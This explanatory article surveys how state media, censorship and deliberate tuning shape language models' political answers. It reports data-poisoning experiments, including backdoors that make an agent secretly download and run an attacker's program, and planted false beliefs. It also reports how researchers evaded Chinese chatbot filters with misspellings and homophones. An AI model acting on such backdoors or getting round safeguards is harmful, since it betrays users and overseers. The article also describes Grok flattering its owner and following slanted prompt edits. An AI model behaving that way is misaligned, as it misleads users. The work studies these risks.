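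Researchers' questions may differ from those people ask, so the fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the answers leaned the same way. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of a sample of these, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a text for work, so a slant in the answer could reach people who never used the model.

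These gaps are small compared with the difference between an American model and a Chinese one. When both answered in the same language, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts.

### Beyond China

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds wherever a state controls the press. The researchers chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could have a large effect on the text written in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

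Where the press was less free, the models were more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions in the national language than in English. The group with the least press freedom included Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Türkiye. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the models responded similarly in both languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The relationship was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians.

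All six studies are necessary because each leaves a gap. Finding state text in an open collection doesn't show that OpenAI used it, and a model that can recite the text may still ignore it when giving an opinion. The Llama experiment establishes cause and effect, but only in a small model under artificial conditions. The comparisons between languages test the models people use, but they don't show what caused the difference. The case for state influence depends on one explanation fitting all of these results better than any other.

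### Could something else explain the gap?

Random variation can't explain the gap, because it would favour each language about half of the time. But people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and a model trained on their writing would reflect that even if the state did nothing. This probably explains some of the gap. Even general web text made Llama more favourable to China, although that text had also passed through Chinese censorship.

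The comparison between countries is the best answer to this objection. National pride alone would produce a gap in free and unfree countries alike, yet the models were not more favorable to Norway in Norwegian, even though Norwegians presumably like Norway. The models also aren't just more flattering in the languages of unfree countries, because the pattern did not appear when they were asked about the United States in those languages.

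However, press freedom is correlated with wealth, education and the amount of text online, and 37 countries are too few to separate the effects of all four. Five other measures of media freedom and censorship gave similar results, but these measures are related to one another. The pattern also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

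Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may tune their models more carefully in English, which could make the English answers more critical. A model may also have learned to adapt its answers to the likely audience, and a question in Vietnamese probably comes from someone in Vietnam. Either could widen the gap even without state text in the training data. But neither explains why scripted news changed Llama more than other Chinese text did. A model that adapts to Vietnamese readers must also have learned from something what those readers are used to.

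The paper uses answers collected between November 2023 and early 2025, from models that the companies have since essentially all retired. The team therefore repeated the main tests on models that were current in spring 2026. Messing (2026), one of its authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer ones tended to have larger gaps.

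Messing also reports that newer models recite far more state text. The size of that increase is uncertain because the test changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, only the newer models received a system prompt telling them to continue the text without comment. This doesn't affect the comparison within each model, and each still recites state phrases at least as well as ordinary web text.

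### Flooding and deletion

A government can change the balance of a body of text by adding documents or removing them. Suppose the web contains 300 documents that praise a leader and 300 that criticise him. If the state publishes 300 more in his favour, 600 out of 900 are favourable. If it instead deletes 150 of the critical ones, 300 out of 450 are favourable. The share is two thirds in both cases. Training is more complicated than counting documents, but the example shows why censorship can have as much effect as propaganda.

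Flooding is easier to detect than deletion because the added text can be found. Waight and colleagues' searches for copied phrases cannot detect deletion. Their comparison between countries reflects both, since a country scores badly on press freedom if its government either scripts the news or bans it.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for how deleting text affects language models. They say a model has censorship bias if learning from the text that remains after censorship, including writers' self-censorship, makes it less likely to express views that censors routinely prohibit. They trained a classifier to sort Chinese text into sanitised and unsanitised, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Using this classifier, they found evidence of censorship bias in every model they evaluated.

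An error rate of 9% is too high for judging a single answer, but it matters less for comparing groups of answers. If the classifier errs equally often in both directions, and a share q of a model's answers really resembles sanitised text, it will report

0.91q + 0.09(1 − q) = 0.09 + 0.82q

A true difference of 20 percentage points between two groups would then appear as 16.4 points. Errors of this kind make a difference look smaller but cannot create one. The result would be less reliable if the classifier erred more often on one group than on the other, for example because a model's prose sounds more official in one setting. Flooding could also make a model's answers sound like sanitised text, so the classifier can't fully separate the two routes.

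The effect on a model also depends on what censors delete. If Chinese censors still mainly remove discussion of protests, as King, Pan and Roberts found they did, deletion would leave a model with little information about protests, while the favourable tone towards leaders would come mostly from flooding.

Waight and colleagues expect influence on a model to be strongest where an institution produces much of the text on a subject, repeats the same wording, and works in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. By their figures, about 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China. No government has comparable control over writing in English or Spanish, because people in many countries write in those languages. Turkmenistan's government can dominate text in Turkmen with far less effort than China needs for Chinese.

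The paper tests this idea on a subject without propaganda, the ages at which children should be vaccinated, by asking three models in the main languages of 59 countries. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and almost 17% if 98% did. The American age was the most common answer in any language, and the models gave it 51% to 69% of the time even for doses where the country's own advice differs. The United States presumably did nothing to cause this, but a parent in another country could still be told the wrong age for a dose.

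Text from governments also has the advantage of being free. State news outlets usually have no paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies or blocking their crawlers. The newspapers may have good reasons for these measures, but together the measures increase the state's share of the text still available for training.

A restriction can also spread abroad by a route other than training text. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that models applied limits on political criticism to users outside the countries that enforce those limits. The board calls the causes unclear, and cautious post-training by developers could produce the same result.

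### Writing for chatbots on purpose

Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. China's scripts, which go back to 2012, were meant for newspaper readers. Other researchers think that a pro-Russian operation already writes text meant for machines.

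The Pravda network is a group of roughly 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few visitors and are awkward to use, the group suggested that they might be aimed at web crawlers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". This is an inference, and the mass publication could also be meant to raise the sites' rank in search engines or to impress whoever pays for it.

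Measurements of the network's success differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story neutrally, with a question that assumed the story was true, and in the role of someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of the 450 answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site.

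The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. NewsGuard picked stories that the network was known to promote, and two of its three phrasings invited a bad answer. Later in 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that the four chatbots it tested cited sources tied to the Russian state in a little over a tenth of answers to neutral questions, but in about a quarter of answers to malicious ones. None of these figures measures how often an ordinary user gets Russian disinformation, because none comes from a representative sample of what users ask.

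Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because other sources are scarce. In their tests, the citations appeared mainly on subjects about which reputable outlets had written little, known as data voids. On well-covered subjects, the network's 3.6 million articles a year seemed to have almost no effect. That is reassuring about most questions, but anyone who invents a story is at first its only source. A network that publishes constantly can therefore create its own data voids and fill them before a journalist has checked the claim.

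These audits also provide little evidence about training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can pass on an article published that morning without having been trained on it. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's pages, which suggests that at least those answers used live search. To influence a model through training, an article must get past the developer's filters, including the removal of duplicates, which is a serious obstacle for sites that mostly republish existing material.

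Live search can favour state media even when nobody is trying to exploit it. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that chatbots often send users to state outlets because these are free to read, while prominent Western outlets charge. A provider can correct this fairly quickly by excluding a site from its search results, but text that has influenced the model's weights continues to affect its answers until the developer retrains it.

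Researchers could separate the two routes by switching search off and asking about stories published before the model's training data was collected. They could also give the model the first half of distinctive sentences from the Pravda sites, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state phrases. If the model completed many of them, the network's text was probably in the training data. To find out whether that text had changed the model's answers, researchers would still need an experiment that adds a known amount of it to the training data.

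## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Waight and colleagues found about 3.1 million Chinese documents containing state-coordinated text. Few organisations can produce that much, so it matters whether a smaller amount could change a model. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what a model does. Researchers study it by planting text themselves, training a model on the data and comparing it with a model trained without the planted text.

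### A share of the data or a number of documents?

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. They reasoned that ordinary text dilutes planted text, so doubling the ordinary text should halve the planted text's influence. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) worked on this assumption in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and planted text made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens. They considered this share realistic because an earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the model family they copied, so an attacker could alter a little under 0.3% of the training data.

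If an attacker had to plant a fixed share of the training data, large models would be well protected, because developers train them on more data. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

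Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of planted documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents each. At every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models read more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet the effect was about the same. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

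250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tuned a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the planted behaviour took hold.

The behaviour in the main experiment was very simple. When a particular odd phrase appeared in the input, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise it was supposed to write normally. Researchers call a planted behaviour that appears only with a trigger a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

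(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The text after the trigger was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50, and 250 documents raised it by more than 200 at every model size.

These results do not show that 250 documents could change what a model generally says about a government or a vaccine. The trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted documents, and adding text on other subjects would not dilute their effect. A well-known subject already has thousands or millions of documents, which the planted ones would have to outweigh. Gibberish is also easier to learn than a consistent opinion. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for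 more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

### Planting a preference

Planting a preference that needs no trigger is a closer test of a general view. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model was given two versions of an answer that were identical except that the company names were swapped. Models without planted text gave the higher probability to the version favouring the company that the planted text promoted 52% to 55% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, the figure was 72% to 74%.

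Here too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the 65-million-parameter model's data was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data was about 284,000. The preference rose by 9.5 percentage points in the small model and 11.1 in the large one, even though the large model's share was a tenth as large. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example.

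### Planting a falsehood

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine* the best-known experiment on false information. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. The increase was modest, but it occurred even though the training set also contained plenty of accurate medical text, including PubMed, a large archive of medical research. NYU Langone reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damage.

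*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how firmly a model holds a particular falsehood, which an increase in harmful answers does not show. The researchers tuned a finished model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 invented documents that imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers and took a false claim for granted. They tested 24 false claims, one at a time. They say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining.

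One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about cakes directly, the researchers had the model write software for an oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. For most of the 24 claims, the tuned models used the falsehood in tasks like these.

The planted beliefs also largely persisted when challenged. Slocum and colleagues found that telling the models they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. When a second model argued against a claim for four turns, the tuned models often replied with arguments that the second model was wrong. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower belief either. In one case, a model chose 450°F even though its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice.

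A false claim is much less durable when it appears only in the system prompt, and models often abandoned it in the same debates. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found a similar difference in a smaller model. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on documents about the fact presented it as their own knowledge and abandoned it less often when a user pushed back. They also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, so planting a single fact can do wider damage.

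Claims that contradict basic knowledge did not take hold as well. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the false law in physics problems but called it wrong when asked to find the errors in a text. Most political falsehoods do not contradict anything so basic. A false account of a minor politician's career is more like another false claim they planted, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022. Claims of that kind took hold well.

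In these experiments, half of the tuning text supported the false claim, and the tuning came after all the model's other training. Only a developer, or someone who alters an open-weight model, can choose that proportion and timing. The results show how firmly a falsehood can be trained into a model, but an outsider who publishes text on the web would have much less control.

### Does planted behaviour survive later training?

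Post-training might remove what a model learned from planted web text. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues found that the amount needed depends on the behaviour being planted. They tested which behaviours survived post-training for helpfulness and safety. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data. Planted preferences between products and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, also survived. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not, probably because safety training contains many examples of refusing such requests.

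However, planted preferences do not always last. When Graf and colleagues tuned their models to follow instructions, the planted company's advantage fell from about 20 percentage points to 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model and 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter one. It fell less in the smallest model, from 18.6 points to 7.4. Graf and colleagues used different post-training data from Zhang and colleagues, so both results may be right.

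A more serious possibility is that planted text could affect agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur on that company's own computers. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from an attacker's server.

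With this trigger, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it may be. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which reaches 92.7% when p is about 0.08. The average success rate of a single attempt could therefore be as low as 8%. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. A company that tested only its agent's abilities would have no reason to suspect anything.

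The result depended heavily on the trigger and on how the planted documents were written. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 10.5% of requests. With the company name as the trigger, changing how the planted documents were written, while keeping their share of the data the same, reduced the rate from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests when planted documents made up 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, but on only 0.8% when they made up 0.01%. These results show that the behaviour can survive at a low rate even with so little planted text. But more planted text should not have less effect, so the figures, each from a single training run, are too noisy to show how the risk falls with the amount.

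Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. The company-name trigger worked on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. In the experiment with company preferences, by contrast, larger models lost more of the effect in post-training. One explanation is that post-training can correct a preference because ordinary conversations include plenty of product comparisons, but those conversations rarely cover what to do when a certain file path appears. Neither experiment included a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues also planted only fixed commands, not more flexible behavior such as adding a different security flaw to each program.

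### What decides whether it works

How well a false claim takes hold depends largely on what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false answer before any tuning. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. This may explain why rare subjects, and languages with little text online, are easier targets, since the model's original training data contains little that contradicts the planted text.

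In the tuning experiments, false beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones. But Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents had a large effect on whether the model used the claim in indirect reasoning, though little effect on its answers to direct questions. A slogan copied onto thousands of websites may therefore teach a model to repeat the slogan without changing much else. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made no clear difference, so a claim may not need a well-known source to influence a model.

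Much less text is enough when a model reads it while answering. *Deep research* systems search for documents and write a report on what they find. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave such systems misleading documents to read. The systems never reached the false conclusion without these documents, but they reached it 54.7% of the time on average with one document and 58.3% with five. An outsider may find it far easier to get such a system to read a single page than to change its weights.

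Before planted text can influence training, it has to reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that the Allen Institute for AI uses for its models. The chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is then

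0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. That is a lot for a person but not for a program. Other developers filter differently, and websites may block automated comments, so the true number could be much higher.

The filters remove pages that are too short, repetitive or badly written, but do not check whether statements are true. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

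## How can a developer tune an error in on purpose?

A developer controls the data filters, post-training and everything that happens to the model afterwards, while an outsider who plants text on the web has to hope that it gets past the filters and survives post-training. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare pretraining filters, post-training and controls on the running service by the access, computing power and skill they require and by how deeply they change a model. The table below divides these methods further and shows whether a downloaded copy of the model would contain the error.

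| Means | Access needed | Computing cost | How long the error lasts | In downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining text | Whole training pipeline | Very high | Until someone trains the missing material in | Yes |
| Choosing examples and raters | Weights | Moderate to high | Until further training removes it | Yes |
| Writing the rules behind the rewards | Weights | Moderate to high | Until further training removes it | Yes |
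| System prompt | Running service | Negligible | Until someone edits the prompt | No |
| Filters on requests and answers | Running service | Negligible to moderate | Until someone removes the filter | No |

### Choosing what the model reads

A filter on pretraining text can be as simple as a list of words. Developers use such lists to discard pornographic pages, and the same program with a different list would discard pages about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann point out that lists of words and websites are enough to remove a particular fact or event. Removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier, because people can express a viewpoint in many ways. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic text and compiling sensitive keywords.

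Filtering the pretraining text is expensive because a developer that changes the filter has to train the model again from the start, and it is also hard to undo. A model cannot reproduce information missing from its pretraining text unless post-training or its current input, such as a web page found by a search, supplies it. Someone who downloads the weights could train the model on the missing material, but would first have to know what was missing.

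Filtering training data is a limited way to censor a model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues argue that the data is too large for a developer to exclude everything objectionable, and that a model can also invent a forbidden statement. A model that has never read about a protest also won't defend the government's response to it. To make the model do that, the developer has to add text, as Slocum and colleagues did with their invented documents, or use post-training.

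### A small bias in the reward

Post-training takes much less computing power than pretraining. The developer can write example answers that favour one side, or recruit raters who share its politics and brief them carefully. The raters do not have to know what their ratings are for.

Even a slight bias among raters can have a large effect. In the standard method, the developer rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps it from forgetting how to write normally. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of answer y to some question, p(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

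Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds it back. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) must be equal for all answers. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The new probability is therefore proportional to the original one times exp(r(y) / β).

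Suppose a model has two equally likely and equally good answers to a question about a border dispute. The answer that favours the developer's own government gets a bonus of 0.2, and β is 0.1. Since exp(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 7.39, the favoured answer becomes 7.39 times as likely as the other, and its probability is

7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88

The model now gives this answer 88% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who asks five times and takes the majority answer will get this answer about 99% of the time. If the developer repeats the training, starting from the tuned model, the probability of the answer on a single try rises to 98%.

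A few raters could produce a bonus of this size. The usual reward model learns a difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If one rater in ten always picks the favoured answer and the rest choose at random, the favoured answer wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of comparisons, and the difference in reward is log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. A developer would see only a mild preference in the ratings, but the language model would give the favoured answer 88% of the time.

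The formula describes ideal training, which continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training usually stops earlier, and developers choose different values of β and reward scales, so the same bonus could have a larger or smaller effect. The bonus also adds far fewer percentage points to the probability of an answer that the model rarely gives. For example, a probability of 1% would rise only to about 7%.

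Because the formula applies to each question separately, the developer can choose the error class by choosing which questions get the bonus. In practice, all answers depend on the same weights, so a bonus on one subject may also change answers on others, which is one way unintended errors arise.

Ball and Hackemann think changes made in post-training are shallower than those made in pretraining. Further training can remove them, and users can sometimes get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat the model's training. But the bias remains in every downloaded copy unless someone takes one of these steps.

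### Writing the rules

Some developers replace much of the human rating with written rules. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and the resulting preferences supply the rewards. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers.

With either method, a developer can change what it rewards by editing a document and retraining, without collecting new ratings. Ball and Hackemann therefore think written rules make a model's slant easier to change repeatedly. Written rules also leave clearer evidence than a biased choice of raters, because an employee who reads an instruction to favour the government can recognise and leak it.

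### The system prompt and Grok

Editing the system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. The best-documented examples concern Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's publicly visible system prompt contained the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

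The unauthorised edit of 14 May 2025 was easier to notice because Grok kept returning to "white genocide" in South Africa. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said the edit had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

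Outsiders could measure the effect of each change to Grok's prompts because they had access to the old versions. The *New York Times* gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

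There is public evidence of intent in this case. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* recounts that in June a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and in the *Times* test Grok now associated the left with more violent incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that instructions from the same period also told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased.

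The new prompt also led Grok to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler", which xAI presumably did not want. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but on 15 July it brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests the slant came mainly from the prompt and not from the weights.

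Grok 4, released that month, searched for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, but the explanation was different. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked a similar question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

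Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. Another of his tests fits this guess. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

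xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025), xAI also said that it wanted to fix the model itself. Outsiders could check the prompt but not the training, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that xAI had not published a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. The evidence therefore favours an accident but cannot exclude a deliberate choice in training.

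It is even less clear why Grok described Musk in November 2025 as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the chatbot. But many of the prompts were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius*. That makes manipulation a poor explanation for those answers, but it does not show whether anyone at xAI asked for the flattery.

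A political slant does not prove intent either. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT often presented left-leaning arguments, although OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity on purpose. The July 2025 case differs because Musk announced a change to a specific kind of answer and the company then rewrote the instructions.

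### Filters around the model

A provider can also add or remove filters without changing the model. Ablove and colleagues studied five Chinese services in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Three experts on Chinese censorship helped them write 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and they asked each version five times. They decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, which let them see text that the server sent but the web page did not display.

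When asked who the leader of China is, Qwen named Xi Jinping, and the server sent the complete answer. A filter then withdrew it, and the web page showed a warning about inappropriate content instead.

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao had a filter that blocked a user's question, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Filters on the answer were less predictable, because they depended on what the model wrote. They removed an answer at least once for 349 combinations of question, language and service, but did so in all five runs for only 29 of them. Some services also blocked questions after a web search but before the model had begun to answer.

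A trained refusal looks different in the traffic because the model itself writes the apology, with no hidden answer behind it. The researchers counted 57 such refusals. On average, a question that produced one did so in only three of five runs. They also found a trained answer that was not a refusal. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen called it a normal rotation of officials in one of five runs. In the other four, it referred to the official account and to reports of an extramarital affair. These were incidental observations in a study of filters, so they do not show how often Chinese models behave this way.

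The filters were also easy to evade. To get past the input filters, the researchers misspelled sensitive words in English and replaced them in Chinese with words that sound the same. To get past the output filters, they asked the model to use substitute words. They eventually obtained a relevant answer to every question that a filter had blocked. Someone who downloads an open-weight version avoids these filters, but the model still refuses questions it was trained to refuse.

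Website users often cannot tell a trained refusal from a filter. DeepSeek's page showed no special warning when a filter blocked a question, and Doubao displayed its blocking message as a normal reply. Asking again helps somewhat because it often gets past a trained refusal or a filter on answers, but it does not get past a filter on questions.

The services differed greatly in how much they blocked, even though they operate under the same national rules. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while Doubao blocked 14. Either the companies interpret the rules differently or some rely more on other means, such as training. The study covers one week, and all five companies have changed their products since.

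### The same methods in a censor's hands

Developers use all these methods for purposes that few people object to, such as keeping bomb-making instructions out of answers. Researchers use the term *alignment* for making a model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods work equally well for censors, because the methods don't determine whose intentions count. In the reward formula, for example, a bonus for refusing has the same effect whether the question is about explosives or a massacre.

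People disagree about when protection becomes censorship, so Ball and Hackemann propose a narrow definition of misuse. They use the term when a developer or state violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

The Chinese services provide some support for their argument. Trained refusals were too unreliable for companies that must obey strict rules, so the companies added filters, which leave traces that outsiders can find. Ablove and colleagues note that training would suit the Chinese government better, since it makes censored answers look like all other answers. If researchers make trained behaviour more reliable, companies could rely less on filters, and users would have fewer signs that anyone had interfered.

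But more reliable training would also make a model better at refusing to help a terrorist. Ball and Hackemann accept this and do not want alignment research to stop. They cite suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and the greater harm badly aligned systems could do when acting unsupervised. They want independent auditors to see how developers align their models, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can go elsewhere.

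They also discuss a libertarian objection, that adults should decide what to ask a model. On this view, jailbreaks protect freedom, like the software people use to get around national internet censorship. But a jailbreak that recovers a forbidden piece of history may also recover instructions for a weapon.

Other critics think the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor by banning a model, without using alignment methods, and because courts in democracies restrain governments and companies. But people are more likely to notice a ban than a slant in a model they can still use. Ball and Hackemann also reply that laws help only where states can enforce them, and that the American constitution's protection of speech may even cover a company that slants its own model.

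### Stated rules and secret loyalties

A company can openly sell a slanted model, and customers who dislike the slant can use a different one. In March 2026, Musk and xAI advertised Grok 4.20 as less politically correct than its competitors (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

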